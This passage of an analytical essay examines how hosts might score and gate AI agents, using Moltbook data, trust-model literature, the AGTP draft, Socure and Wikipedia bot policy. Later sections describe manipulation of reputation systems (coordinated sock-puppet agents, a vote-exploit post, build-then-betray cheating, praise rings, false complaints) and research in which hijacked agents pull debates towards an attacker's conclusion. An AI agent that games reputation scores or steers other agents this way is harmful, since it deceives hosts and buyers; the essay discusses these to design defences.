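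Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe the owners very differently. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Owners had linked 106,916 X accounts to agents, and all but eight of these accounts had only one agent each. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the forum had no bot farms.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers, as you would expect if people had opened many of them just to pass the check. The count also leaves out agents without a linked account. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared naming patterns, activity at the same times and duplicate text among 27,269 agents, and found signs of coordination in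 13.7% of them. In the largest case, 136 differently named agents posted the same text 2,411 times.

### Activity on a timer

Moltbook instructed its agents through OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that makes an agent work through a list of tasks. From 5 February, the agent fetched a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed the steps in it, such as reading the feed, commenting and perhaps posting. The owner only had to install the heartbeat instructions once.

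The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found individual posts stayed at the top of the feed for more than 17 days. Agents therefore came back to the same posts and commented again, which brought some posts to over 113,000 comments. An agent that visits every half hour makes 816 visits in 17 days, so about 140 such agents would produce 113,000 comments if they commented on every visit.

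Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each change. Around 1 March, a new version instructed agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The same version made upvoting whatever they enjoyed a specific step, while earlier files had only recommended voting in general terms. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

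These comparisons have no control group, other events confound them, and the data end a few days after the last change. But if the instructions caused even half of the fall in posting, a host that scores agents by how much they post is partly measuring the effect of its own instruction file.

Regular posting is no better as a sign of commitment. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) instead used it to separate agents running on a timer from agents that a person was prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% posted regularly (a coefficient of variation below 0.5) and 36.8% irregularly (above 1). Six themes had made Moltbook famous, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and none began with an account that clearly posted regularly. Li concludes that people were behind most of this content, although two of the six originators had posted too little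 to classify.

Li mainly checks the method using the shutdown after the security breach. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself could have made regular accounts look irregular. If an agent's record has ten four-hour gaps between posts and then one 44-hour gap, including the long gap in the calculation raises the coefficient from 0 to about 1.5.

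An irregular account may also be entirely automatic. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study were irregular. One of the 99 performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. These agents seem to have run scripts that worked in bursts. A gate that rewarded regularity would therefore penalise some scripts and some people, and anyone could satisfy it by setting a timer.

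### Whether agents talked to each other

Three studies measured how often contact on Moltbook went both ways.

| | Li | Zhang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to early February | 28 January to 5 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Posts | 91,792 | 137,485 | 1,312,238 |
| Comments | 405,707 | 345,580 | 6.7 million |
| Contacts that went both ways | 1.1% | 4.1% | 3.3% |

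The differences between the studies are small compared with the gap with human networks, for which the papers cite figures between 20% and 60%. The human figures mix comments with follows, so the size of the gap is approximate. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. The second figure may be somewhat too high because Moltbook's interface did not deliver all nested comments, although the researchers collected the busiest discussions a second time to reduce the problem.

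Fast replies did not show interest either. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, and a classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. Until March, the task list did not tell agents to check for replies to their own posts, which may explain much of the silence. An agent on Moltbook with no reciprocal contacts was following its instructions, so a host could hardly treat this as evidence of bad character.

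Few agents stayed long. Of those with at least five actions, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended. Some may have come back later, so this figure may overstate how many had left for good. Their accounts kept getting older whether or not they came back.

### Votes that measured very little

Votes are supposed to show the quality of posts, which a post count doesn't measure. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data from Moltbook, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvote. Karma was almost unrelated to activity across all agents (a correlation of 0.05), and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that such accounts received their karma from outside rather than by taking part.

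Vote manipulation is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a post with working code that exploited a fault in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The four highest-scoring posts in their data had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, though they counted only 27,269 agents on the forum. Three of the four accounts that wrote these posts, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, also appear in Li's study. Together with another account, they wrote 32% of the comments Li collected, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that a single operator ran all four. Measured by volume and votes, these accounts would have had some of the best engagement scores on the forum.

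No post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data has more than 7,858 upvotes, which suggests that Moltbook had removed the inflated votes or the posts that received them. But votes were a poor guide to which accounts were harmful. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 200 for the forum as a whole. An automatic classifier labelled the content, so the selection of these ten accounts is approximate.

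### Moltbook since Meta bought it

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, which then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Meta seems to have mainly wanted the accounts and their links to people. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, Meta executive Vishal Shah called Moltbook "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

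On 1 October, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 (7.3%) were verified and linked to a human, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). To claim an agent, its owner must confirm an email address and publish a code on X. Moltbook may also give the agent a puzzle before its post appears, to check that the poster is a machine.

Moltbook introduced these puzzles on 25 February, but a spammer's agent can solve them as easily as anyone else's. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in the following week the number of posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused the increase, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

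The forum has become more technical, and a few accounts write a larger share of the posts. Exame analysed 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments and found that posts about building agents rose from 15.7% of the total in the early weeks to 27.6% between June and September. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the recent posts in the sample, up from 6% when the forum was at its most popular. Moltbook's documentation still recommends that agents visit every 30 minutes. The three studies of reciprocity all end before the purchase, so they can't show whether the remaining agents have better conversations.

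### Measures that are harder to manufacture

Elapsed time keeps some value because computing power can't make 30 days pass faster. A waiting period stops an attacker who thinks of the attack today, and it gives other members time to notice problems. Moltbook tried a short version in February, limiting agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. The average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, although a burst of comments just before the change probably exaggerates the drop. First-day posts barely changed and averaged 3.57, above the limit of three, so either Moltbook did not strictly enforce the post limit or agents found a way around it.

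Like probation, though, a waiting period does little against an attacker who opens many accounts in advance. The host can make this harder by counting only the weeks in which an agent completed a paid job for an unrelated principal, so that the attacker has to find real work for each account.

Variety of partners is the other measure worth keeping, if the host counts principals instead of accounts. A simple count is easy to pad with one-off contacts, so it helps to weight each partner by its share of the work. If *s*_i is the share that an agent does for principal *i*, the effective number of partners is

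1 / Σ *s*_i².

If the logistics firm's agent did its 400 jobs for 20 unrelated buyers, 20 jobs each, its effective number is 20. If it did 320 jobs for one buyer and 20 for each of four others, the number is 1/(0.64 + 4 × 0.0025), or about 1.5. If the 20 buyers in the first case are accounts of two principals with ten each, the number falls to 2. An attacker can still raise the number, but each additional partner must be either a stranger who agrees to deal with the agent or another principal the attacker has faked.

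The volume and regularity of an agent's activity, and the number of replies it gets, should count for little or nothing, since anyone can produce all of them with a timer and a second account. Accepted jobs are better evidence, but they already count towards reputation. Counting them again as volume would let the same 400 jobs satisfy two requirements.

The variety measure also produces false refusals. An honest agent that works full-time for one large client has an effective number close to 1, however long it has done so. That is a poor reason to stop it from trading, because its trades affect only the client and perhaps a few other buyers. The requirement is easier to defend for voting, because an agent that depends on one client may well vote as that client wishes. The marketplace could therefore require six months of paid work and an effective number of at least ten before an agent may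 vote. The logistics firm's agent would qualify with its 20 unrelated buyers. Fifty agents that the firm had set up to trade only with one another would fail, because they would have no independent partners.

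## Combining the scores into a decision

The marketplace sets separate requirements for each right and never merges an agent's scores into one number. A host could instead merge the four scores and compare the result with a single threshold. This is simpler to run, but the host must then decide how much a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another.

### Five rules and three agents

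Suppose three agents apply for the same right.

| Agent | Identity | Reputation | Community | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Agent A belongs to a registered firm and scores fairly well on everything. Agent B has little to identify it beyond a key, but it has an excellent record and is constantly active. Agent C also belongs to a registered firm but has just joined. Nobody has rated its work, so the host assumes a reputation of 0.5.

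A **weighted mean** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights it is the ordinary average, so an agent that loses 0.3 on identity can make up for it by gaining 0.3 on engagement.

The **geometric mean** multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root. If one of an agent's scores halves, another must double to keep the mean the same, and if any score is zero, the mean is zero regardless of the others.

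The **minimum** is the lowest of the four scores. It allows no compensation.

A **floor on each dimension** sets a separate minimum for each score, as the marketplace does. A host can use floors alone or apply them first and then take a mean.

With **tiers**, identity alone decides which tier an agent belongs to, and the other scores decide what it may do within that tier.

| Rule | Bar | A | B | C | Admitted |
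|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.425 | A and B |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.31 | A |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| Floors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the mean | 0.65 | 0.75 | Fails on identity | Fails on community and engagement | A |
| Tier with identity of at least 0.8, then the mean of the other three | 0.65 | 0.70 | Lower tier (0.87) | 0.27 | A |

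The minimum needs a lower bar because an agent's lowest score is usually well below its average. At 0.65 even A would fail.

The rules give different results only for B. Under the mean, B gets in because of its perfect engagement score. If B had A's engagement score of 0.6, its mean would be 0.60 and it would fail. Engagement is also easy to raise, because anyone can use a timer to produce a lot of activity.

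The host could give identity more weight. If the other three scores split the remaining weight equally, B fails once identity's weight passes about 0.33. But an agent with the same identity score and perfect scores elsewhere would still pass. To keep out every agent with an identity score of 0.2, the host has to raise the weight above 0.4375. At that weight, an agent with a perfect identity score needs an average of only 0.38 on the other three scores, so a strong identity score can make up for a poor record.

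The geometric mean is stricter than the ordinary mean but still lets high scores partly make up for a low one. If the passing threshold is 0.65, an agent with 0.2 for identity and 1 for everything else passes with a score of 0.67. A single low score guarantees failure only if it is below 0.18.

Using the minimum score is too strict. The logistics firm's agent would fail because of its community score of 0.4, despite its excellent job record, while an agent with 0.5 on everything would pass. Using the minimum also treats 0.5 for identity as comparable to 0.5 for engagement, although the host measures them in completely different ways. Separate floors for each score avoid this problem because the host can set each floor on that score's own scale. But with a floor of 0.50, the host treats an agent at 0.49 very differently from one at 0.50, even when the difference is just noise.

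### When compensation makes sense

A high score can reasonably make up for a low one if the two are separate evidence about the same thing. A record of accepted jobs and recommendations from past customers both help predict how well an agent will do its next job, so a long record can make up for few recommendations.

Identity is different because the value of the other scores depends on it. If the same person runs B and B's customers, B's reputation of 0.9 is not evidence that B behaves well. Suppose that agents with records like B's behave well 95% of the time if the record is genuine and 20% of the time if it is manufactured. If the host believes that 90% of such records are genuine among agents with strong identities, it should put the probability of good conduct at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If it believes that only 40% are genuine among agents with identities as weak as B's, the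 probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.50. A good record should therefore count for less when identity is weak, but in a weighted mean a reputation of 0.9 adds the same amount whatever the identity score.

B may still be an honest hobbyist, or work for someone who cannot get a credential. The host can partly check this by looking at the customers' identities. If twenty unconnected registered firms accepted B's work, the record is probably genuine even though B is anonymous. A victim would still have no one to sue, so the host might keep an identity floor for large trades or require a deposit. For posting, it could let B's record make up for its missing name.

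### Weighted trust before language models

Researchers combined several kinds of trust in software agents long before language-model agents existed. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* uses a weighted sum. In its example, an agent's reputation as a good seller is 0.2 times its reputation for prompt delivery, plus 0.2 times its reputation on price, plus 0.6 times its reputation for quality. Each reputation ranges from −1 to 1. A seller that scores 1 on quality and price but −1 on prompt delivery still gets 0.6 overall. That might suit a patient buyer but not one with a deadline, so *REGRET* lets each agent choose its own aspects and weights.

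Griffiths (2005), in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust*, used a weighted geometric mean. His agents choose partners to run computing tasks. They keep separate trust values for whether a partner completes the task, keeps to the expected cost, finishes on time and delivers the expected quality. To score a partner, an agent raises each of these values, and the partner's advertised cost and quality, to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. In one example, the first partner is better at completing tasks and the second is better on cost and quality. With nearly equal weights, the first wins by 6.74 to 5.41. With more weight on cost and quality, the second wins by 6.12 to 5.97. The agent can therefore change its priorities by adjusting the weights, without collecting new evidence.

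Griffiths also rounds trust values into bands before comparing them, since a difference between 0.5 and 0.50001 probably means nothing. In his simulations, 30 agents each had 500 tasks to delegate. With more than ten bands, agents that kept the dimensions separate had as few failures as agents that used a single overall trust score, but no fewer. The work they received was better, with quality about 30% higher at around 20 bands, but they also paid more for each completed task. Agents that chose partners by advertised quality got the worst work, because unreliable partners tended to advertise high quality.

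These models help an agent choose between partners, which only requires knowing who ranks higher. A gate decides about one agent at a time, so the size of the score matters too. Griffiths warns that his trust values "merely represent comparative values". A host using such values has no particular reason to set its threshold at 0.65 rather than 0.6 or 0.7.

### Setting the bar from the stakes

A bar needs a probability. Let *p* be the probability that an agent behaves well if the host allows a particular action. Good conduct brings a gain *G* and bad conduct a loss *L*. Allowing the action is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. The host should therefore allow it when

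*p* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Every action needs its own bar, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Action | Gain | Loss | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public posts | $0.10 | $0.01 | 0.09 |
| Post | $1 | $1 | 0.50 |
| Sell a $20 job | $4 | $20 | 0.83 |
| Sell a $2,000 job | $100 | $2,000 | 0.95 |

The host can estimate *p*, the probability that A will behave well, from how earlier agents with scores near A's mean of 0.75 behaved in the same kind of action. The mean itself is not that probability. If 92 of 100 such agents behaved well when selling $20 jobs, A meets the threshold for those jobs. A would miss the higher threshold for $2,000 jobs even if *p* were the same. Since a larger sum is more tempting to steal, *p* is probably lower for the larger jobs, and the host should estimate it separately. It will have fewer large jobs to learn from, and none from agents it refused.

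The result also depends on whose gains and losses the host counts. A marketplace that takes a fee on every sale and leaves buyers to bear the losses has a small *L*. If it sets bars by counting only its own gains and losses, it will admit too many cheats. Some actions, such as voting, have no obvious monetary value. The formula is still useful there because using it requires the host to state how many good votes would make up for one bad one. If the answer is nine, the bar is 0.9.

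This rule doesn't take into account how sure the host is of *p*. A short record and a long one can both score 0.9 under the beta formula, and for a single sale, a host that cares only about average gains should treat them alike. But short records are easier to fake, so an agent with a short one is more likely to cheat than its score implies. The length of the record also matters if the host is about to allow a hundred sales without checking again.

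### Missing and uncertain scores

C has no reputation score because nobody has rated its work. The host assumed 0.5, but it could also have left reputation out, which gives C a mean of 0.40, or counted it as 0, which gives 0.30. The host should first check whether this choice changes the decision. Even with a perfect reputation, C's mean would be only 0.55, so C fails the 0.65 bar whatever the host assumes. If C's community and engagement scores were both 0.6, its mean could be anywhere from 0.525 to 0.775, which is on both sides of the bar. The host would then need more evidence or a low-risk way to let C in.

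Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, give each kind of evidence a reliability between 0 and 1 as well as a value. Their model has four sources: an agent's own dealings with the other agent, general rules about roles (such as a belief that government sellers keep their promises), reports from witnesses, and references that the other agent supplies about itself. For ratings, reliability rises with the number of ratings up to a set limit and falls when they vary a lot. If source *k* has value *T*_k, importance *W*_k and reliability *ρ*_k, the combined value is

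*T* = Σ *W*_k *ρ*_k *T*_k / Σ *W*_k *ρ*_k,

and the overall reliability is Σ *W*_k *ρ*_k / Σ *W*_k. A missing source has a reliability of 0, so it drops out of the first formula and lowers the second.

The same method works for a trust profile. Suppose the four dimensions are equally important and the host gives C reliabilities of 1 for identity, 0 for reputation, 0.5 for community and 1 for engagement. C's score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2.5 = 0.44, with an overall reliability of 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The host can then set a minimum for each number and distinguish an agent that is doing badly from one it knows little about.

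In simulations with 100 service providers, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using SPORAS, an older system that treats all ratings equally. The set-up helped FIRE, which gives more weight to an agent's own experience. Providers gave worse service to customers further away, so another customer's rating was a poor guide. All agents also reported honestly. A later thesis on FIRE, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, adds a measure of how credible each reporter is.

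If an agent controls which scores the host sees, leaving out missing scores lets it raise its mean by hiding a bad one. An agent with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.575 and fails. If it hides its reputation score of 0.1, it passes, because its mean rises to 0.73 when the host leaves the score out and to 0.675 when the host assumes 0.5. Huynh and colleagues similarly expect an agent to present only its best references. A host should therefore assume the lowest value for a score that an agent has withheld, and use the neutral value only for agents that nobody has rated.

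Sabater and Sierra's REGRET replaces the 0.5 guess with a better one for some newcomers. When an agent has no record with another, it can use the reputation of the other's group. If C's firm already runs ten agents with good records, the host could start C near their average. Likewise, a firm with ten bad agents cannot get a fresh start by registering an eleventh. This is unfair to C if it is better than the firm's other agents, but its own record will soon outweigh the guess.

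### Old evidence

Sabater and Sierra tested how quickly a score reacts when an agent builds a good record and then starts to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 3,000, a user behaved at a level of 2,400 for about 66 dealings and at 720 for the next 134. An average over all 200 dealings would still be about 1,270. REGRET counted only the last 20 ratings, so after 20 bad dealings the good record no longer affected the score. SPORAS also reacted quickly, but the method then used by Amazon's auction site, which averaged all ratings, did not.

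A window of 20 ratings does nothing if the agent stops working altogether. Griffiths handles this by letting trust drift back towards its starting value over time. In each period without new experience, the trust value *T* becomes

*T* − (*T* − *T*_initial)/*ω*,

where *ω* sets the speed. With a starting value of 0.5 and *ω* of 10, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.86 after one period and to 0.69 after seven. A bad score recovers at the same speed, from 0.1 to 0.31 over seven periods. That is sensible if the bad work came from a faulty model that the principal has since replaced. It is much less sensible if the principal committed fraud, because a cheat could simply wait. A host could let a principal's record of fraud fade more slowly than its agents' record of careless work, or not at all.

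### Separate bars for gaining and losing a right

Suppose an agent needs an acceptance rate of at least 0.9 to sell, and 90 of its 100 jobs have been accepted. One more rejection lowers its rate to 0.891, and it loses the right to sell. It would need nine accepted jobs in a row to get back to 0.9, but it can't do any jobs unless it can sell.

The host can avoid this by setting a lower bar for losing the right than for gaining it. If the lower bar is 0.85, the agent keeps its right until it fails six times in a row. The stakes can justify the difference. Suspending an agent that is in the middle of other jobs also costs something, say *K*. The host should then let it carry on as long as *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is at least −*K*, which means

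*p* ≥ (*L* − *K*)/(*G* + *L*).

For the $20 job, with *K* at $2, this bar is 18/24 = 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a newcomer.

The drawback is that two agents with the same score may have different rights. An agent at 0.86 can keep selling while a newcomer at 0.89 cannot start. A dishonest agent can also earn the right to sell and then let its work slip to just above the lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be no wider than the harm from interruptions justifies, and clear fraud should lead to immediate suspension, whatever the agent's average score.

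### Starting with small limits

Newcomers have no record to get them past a high bar. The host usually puts them on probation, letting them do the same things on a small scale. A smaller job has a lower bar only if the loss shrinks proportionally more than the gain. A $1 job with a gain of $0.20 and a loss of $1 has the same bar as the $20 job, 0.83. If half of all newcomers are cheats, the host loses money on average by allowing either job.

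The host makes up for this loss with what it learns. Suppose honest newcomers always deliver, cheats always cheat at the first chance, and an honest newcomer that passes its first job then sells ten more $20 jobs.

- If the host refuses all newcomers, it gains nothing.
- If it lets them start with a $20 job, it gains 0.5 × $44 − 0.5 × $20 = $12 per newcomer.
- If it lets them start with a $1 job, it gains 0.5 × $40.20 − 0.5 × $1 = $19.60 per newcomer.

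A patient cheat delivers the $1 job and then cheats on the first $20 job. If all cheats do this, the last figure falls to about $10, which is worse than having no probation.

To deal with patient cheats, the host has to raise the limit gradually. At each stage, the amount an agent could steal should be less than the cost of returning to that stage under a new name. If a new identity costs $2 and each round of probation means forgoing $1, an agent should be able to steal less than $2 on entry, less than $3 after one round, and so on. The host should also apply the limit to each principal instead of each account, since someone with fifty accounts could otherwise steal fifty times as much.

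### AGTP's tiers and scores

AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) contains its rules on trust. The specification, last updated on 30 October, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hood calls it an early working draft with placeholders. He submitted it as an individual and works for the company Nomotic. His scheme's top tier requires agents to use a package format called .nomo, so the company may well benefit if others adopt the draft.

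The scheme combines tiers with a score. Tier 1 agents have a verified registration, for example through a check that the registrant controls an internet domain. They may make payments, pass on authority and work with other organisations. Tier 2 agents claim to belong to an organisation but have not proved it. Hood limits them to two kinds of read-only query unless they have a special certificate. Their identity documents must also include a warning. Tier 3 is for experiments and must not be put to real use.

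The score runs from 0 to 1, and new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60. A good score does not move an agent up a tier. In Hood's example, a Tier 1 agent has a score of 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent has 0.85. The Tier 2 agent still cannot make payments without the certificate, however well it behaves.

But Hood's advice on calculating the score conflicts with this separation. He lists five dimensions: provenance, attestation (technical evidence about how the agent runs), behavioural history, peer reputation and compliance. Provenance includes how the agent proved its identity at registration, which also determines its tier. He recommends letting low provenance or attestation pull down the whole score rather than taking a plain average. An issuer that followed this advice would give most Tier 2 agents a low score, so his example of a well-behaved Tier 2 agent with a score of 0.85 would rarely occur.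 The advice is sound for a host that uses only one number, but with tiers already in place, it would be clearer to leave identity out of the score.

The tiers are also weaker evidence than they seem. B's owner could cheaply buy a domain and pass the domain check. Tier 1 also requires a certificate chain signed by a certificate authority, but the value of that signature depends largely on what the authority checked. Hood treats an entry in a public log as equally strong evidence, although such a log mainly makes it hard to alter a registration unnoticed and doesn't show that the registrant has anything to lose.

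Hood's draft treats missing data more carefully. An issuer marks a dimension as null if it has no value for this agent, and omits the dimension if it never calculates it. In the sample document, peer reputation is null and the other four values are 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85. The overall score is 0.78, although the mean of the four is 0.825. Replacing the null with 0.6 and averaging all five values would give 0.78, but so would many other formulas, and the draft doesn't specify one.

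Every score must also carry the time of its calculation. In the June version, Hood told recipients to reject a score without one, and in the October version he tells them to treat the agent as having no score. He recommends that a score be at most 24 hours old for reading, five minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for purchases. But he also allows issuers to recalculate the scores of agents that make purchases as rarely as every five minutes. At that rate, a score would be too old for a purchase nine times out of ten. Even a score calculated ten seconds ago may depend entirely on jobs that the agent did before its principal changed the model.

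Hood lets whoever receives the score set the thresholds. He expects scoring companies to compete as credit bureaus do, and he describes their formulas as intellectual property. But he also recommends that they publish their methods and weights, which they may be reluctant to do. The draft leaves open how agents move between tiers, how an agent loses Tier 1 status when it loses its domain, and how to calculate behavioural history. Until somebody settles these points, two hosts could both follow the draft and treat the same agent very differently.

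Another Internet-Draft, by Sharif (2026), takes a similar approach. It replaces an earlier proposal for agents' payments and extends it to any action that needs permission based on trust.

### Scores that arrive separately

Socure leaves more of the decision to its customers. It gives them separate scores for identity, authorization and risk, along with a composite of the three, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). A bank can require a minimum authorization score before it looks at the other scores. If an agent's principal never allowed it to move money, a good history shouldn't make up for that. A bank that uses only the composite loses this safeguard unless Socure's formula already includes such a minimum. The launch coverage doesn't describe the formula.

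Socure also scores agents that carry no credential, such as those that log in to a bank with the customer's password. In place of a credential, it probably relies on what it knows about the customer and the device. That may work well when the agent is acting for the customer. An intruder who has taken over the customer's account could benefit from the same good history, though Socure says its risk score covers signs of impersonation.

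Socure has an interest in how hosts combine scores because it sells identity checks. Its chief executive, Johnny Ayers, argues that banks should concentrate on finding out which human is behind an agent. He may be right, but a bank that agreed would give the most weight to the part of the profile that Socure is best placed to sell. Nobody outside the company has published a test of whether its scores predict harm. Its credential for agents is not yet on general sale. Help Net Security expects it in the first quarter of 2027 and Biometric Update in the second.

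### Wikipedia's approval of bots

English Wikipedia has admitted automated editors for more than twenty years without scoring them. Its bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, to have its own account and a responsible operator, and to be approved by the Bot Approvals Group, a group of editors that also supervises the bots. These requirements work like floors, since a very useful bot with an irresponsible operator does not qualify. They also cover both sides of the stakes calculation, because a harmless but useless bot gives the community no reason to take any risk.

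On Wikipedia, people gain rights by making edits, but software gets more scrutiny as its activity increases. According to policy text quoted on the Bot Approvals Group talk page, a tool is more likely to count as a bot if it works faster, makes more edits or involves less human attention. Creating pages automatically on a large scale needs separate approval, so a good record at fixing spelling doesn't entitle a bot to write articles.

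The approval process can also include probation. A draft discussed in *Bot policy/Archive 22*, an archive of Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, proposed a trial of about a month for bots whose task did not yet have wide acceptance. During the trial, every edit summary would link to the bot's request for approval, so that anyone who noticed a bad edit would know where to object. The community would then reconsider the bot before approving it. The draft also added a way to appeal and re-examine approvals.

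Unlike the formulas above, human reviewers can ask what a bot is for and whether anyone wants it. But each request takes them time, which is manageable when each bot has one well-defined task and an operator who can answer questions. A marketplace with 50,000 agents, whose models may change without notice, could not review them all this way. It could still require human approval for the few rights where one mistake affects everyone, such as vouching for other agents, and use a formula for small sales.

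## How profiles are gamed

When a host grants rights according to scores, some principals will raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. That may be honest work, but a principal may also build a good record in order to exploit it later, arrange for others to praise it, file false complaints against rivals, or use its standing in an easy field to gain trust in a sensitive one. Cheats who are caught can often return under a new name, so defences have to work before the damage is done as well as after.

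### Building a record to betray it

The patient cheat, who delivers small jobs in order to steal on a large one, has a well-known human counterpart in open-source software. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden back door. Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it a few weeks later while looking into slow logins.

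Checks for fake reviews don't catch an attacker who builds a genuine record and then cheats. Building the record may cost the attacker nothing, since small jobs pay. By cheating, the attacker gives up future income. If an agent earns $4 a round and has a 0.9 chance of still being in business each following round, its expected future income is 4 × 0.9/0.1 = $36. It would lose money overall by stealing $30 but come out ahead by stealing $50. A principal who is about to close the business loses no future income by stealing any amount.

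The host can remove much of the temptation by holding each payment until the buyer has accepted the work. Even an agent with a good record then can't collect payment for work it doesn't deliver. Holding payment doesn't help when the buyer can't detect a defect, such as a back door, before accepting the work. For that kind of work, the host can require a deposit that it may seize months later, or a second review by an agent with a different principal.

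### Praise rings

Members of a praise ring give one another good ratings for work that nobody needed. On the marketplace they would have to buy jobs from one another, which costs them only the host's fee. If the fee is 5%, sixty sham jobs at $1 each cost the ring $3.

Where the host doesn't hold payments, it can use its fee to deter theft by capping the value of an agent's prepaid, unfinished work at 5% of the agent's past sales. A ring that wants to steal $400 must then put through $8,000 of sham sales and pay $400 in fees. The logistics firm's agent, with 400 jobs at $20 each, gets the same $400 limit from its ordinary business. The limit does little against build-then-betray, because an agent with real sales has earned more than it paid in fees.

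Counting ratings by principal defeats a ring run by one firm, but an attacker can also take over agents that belong to other people. Reid and colleagues describe research by Cui and Du on debates between agents. An attacker controlled a minority of the participants, which argued confidently and pulled the others towards the attacker's conclusion. Each account in a ring of hijacked agents traces back to a different, genuine principal, so the host would have to notice the behaviour instead, such as a dozen unrelated agents praising the same newcomer within an hour.

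### False complaints

A false complaint can be more effective than false praise, since a good score falls faster than a poor one rises. The host can accept complaints only from buyers who have paid, but a rival can get around this by paying for one small job.

The host can also ask complainants for a deposit, which they lose if it rejects the complaint. Suppose a rival gains $30 from a successful false complaint and the host rejects 60% of false complaints. To make false complaints unprofitable on average, the deposit must be at least $20, since 0.6 × $20 = 0.4 × $30. Honest buyers have to post it too. If the host wrongly rejects one honest complaint in five, honest complainants lose an average of $4 in deposits, so complaining to recover a loss of less than $5 isn't worthwhile. An agent could then cheat many buyers out of $3 each without receiving any complaints.

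Deposits also discourage negative reports, the feedback that networks most need. Reid and colleagues warn that when language models pass on and combine gossip, they tend to give praise too much weight compared with criticism. They therefore want reputation systems to reward negative reports, which no system in use did when they wrote in August 2026. But rewarding every negative report would give rivals a reason to lie. A host could limit the reward to complaints that others can check, such as a complaint that a delivered file failed a test agreed in advance. It could also cap how far one principal's complaints can lower a score.

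### Standing carried into another field

An agent can build a good reputation in work where it has nothing to gain by cheating, then use that reputation to cheat in another kind of work. In a study of distributed agent networks, Zhang and colleagues simulated this attack with 100 agents and five kinds of work. The attackers built reputations for generating code by giving good service and praising one another, then moved into security review and gave bad service. The table compares ways of choosing which agent to hire.

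| Method | Attack success rate | Attackers' return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.8% | 3.35 |
| One EigenTrust score for all fields | 37.6% | 6.52 |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each field | 21.6% | 3.32 |
| Linked field scores, with deposits forfeited on proof of fraud | 2.9% | −0.80 |
| Linked field scores without forfeiture | 33.3% | 5.66 |

The single score, EigenTrust, did worse than random choice because it sent buyers to the attackers. It did better than random choice in a simpler test with one field and no transfer of reputation, where attackers succeeded 3.9% of the time, against 14.1% with random choice.

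Separate scores removed the harm but were no better than having no reputation system. Most of the improvement came from forfeited deposits. Two features designed for transfers, one that gives less weight to unrelated fields and one that penalises uneven conduct, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because generating code and reviewing it are closely related. They suggest a move from creative writing to security review would be a better test. For now, their results are better evidence for deposits than for scoring each field separately.

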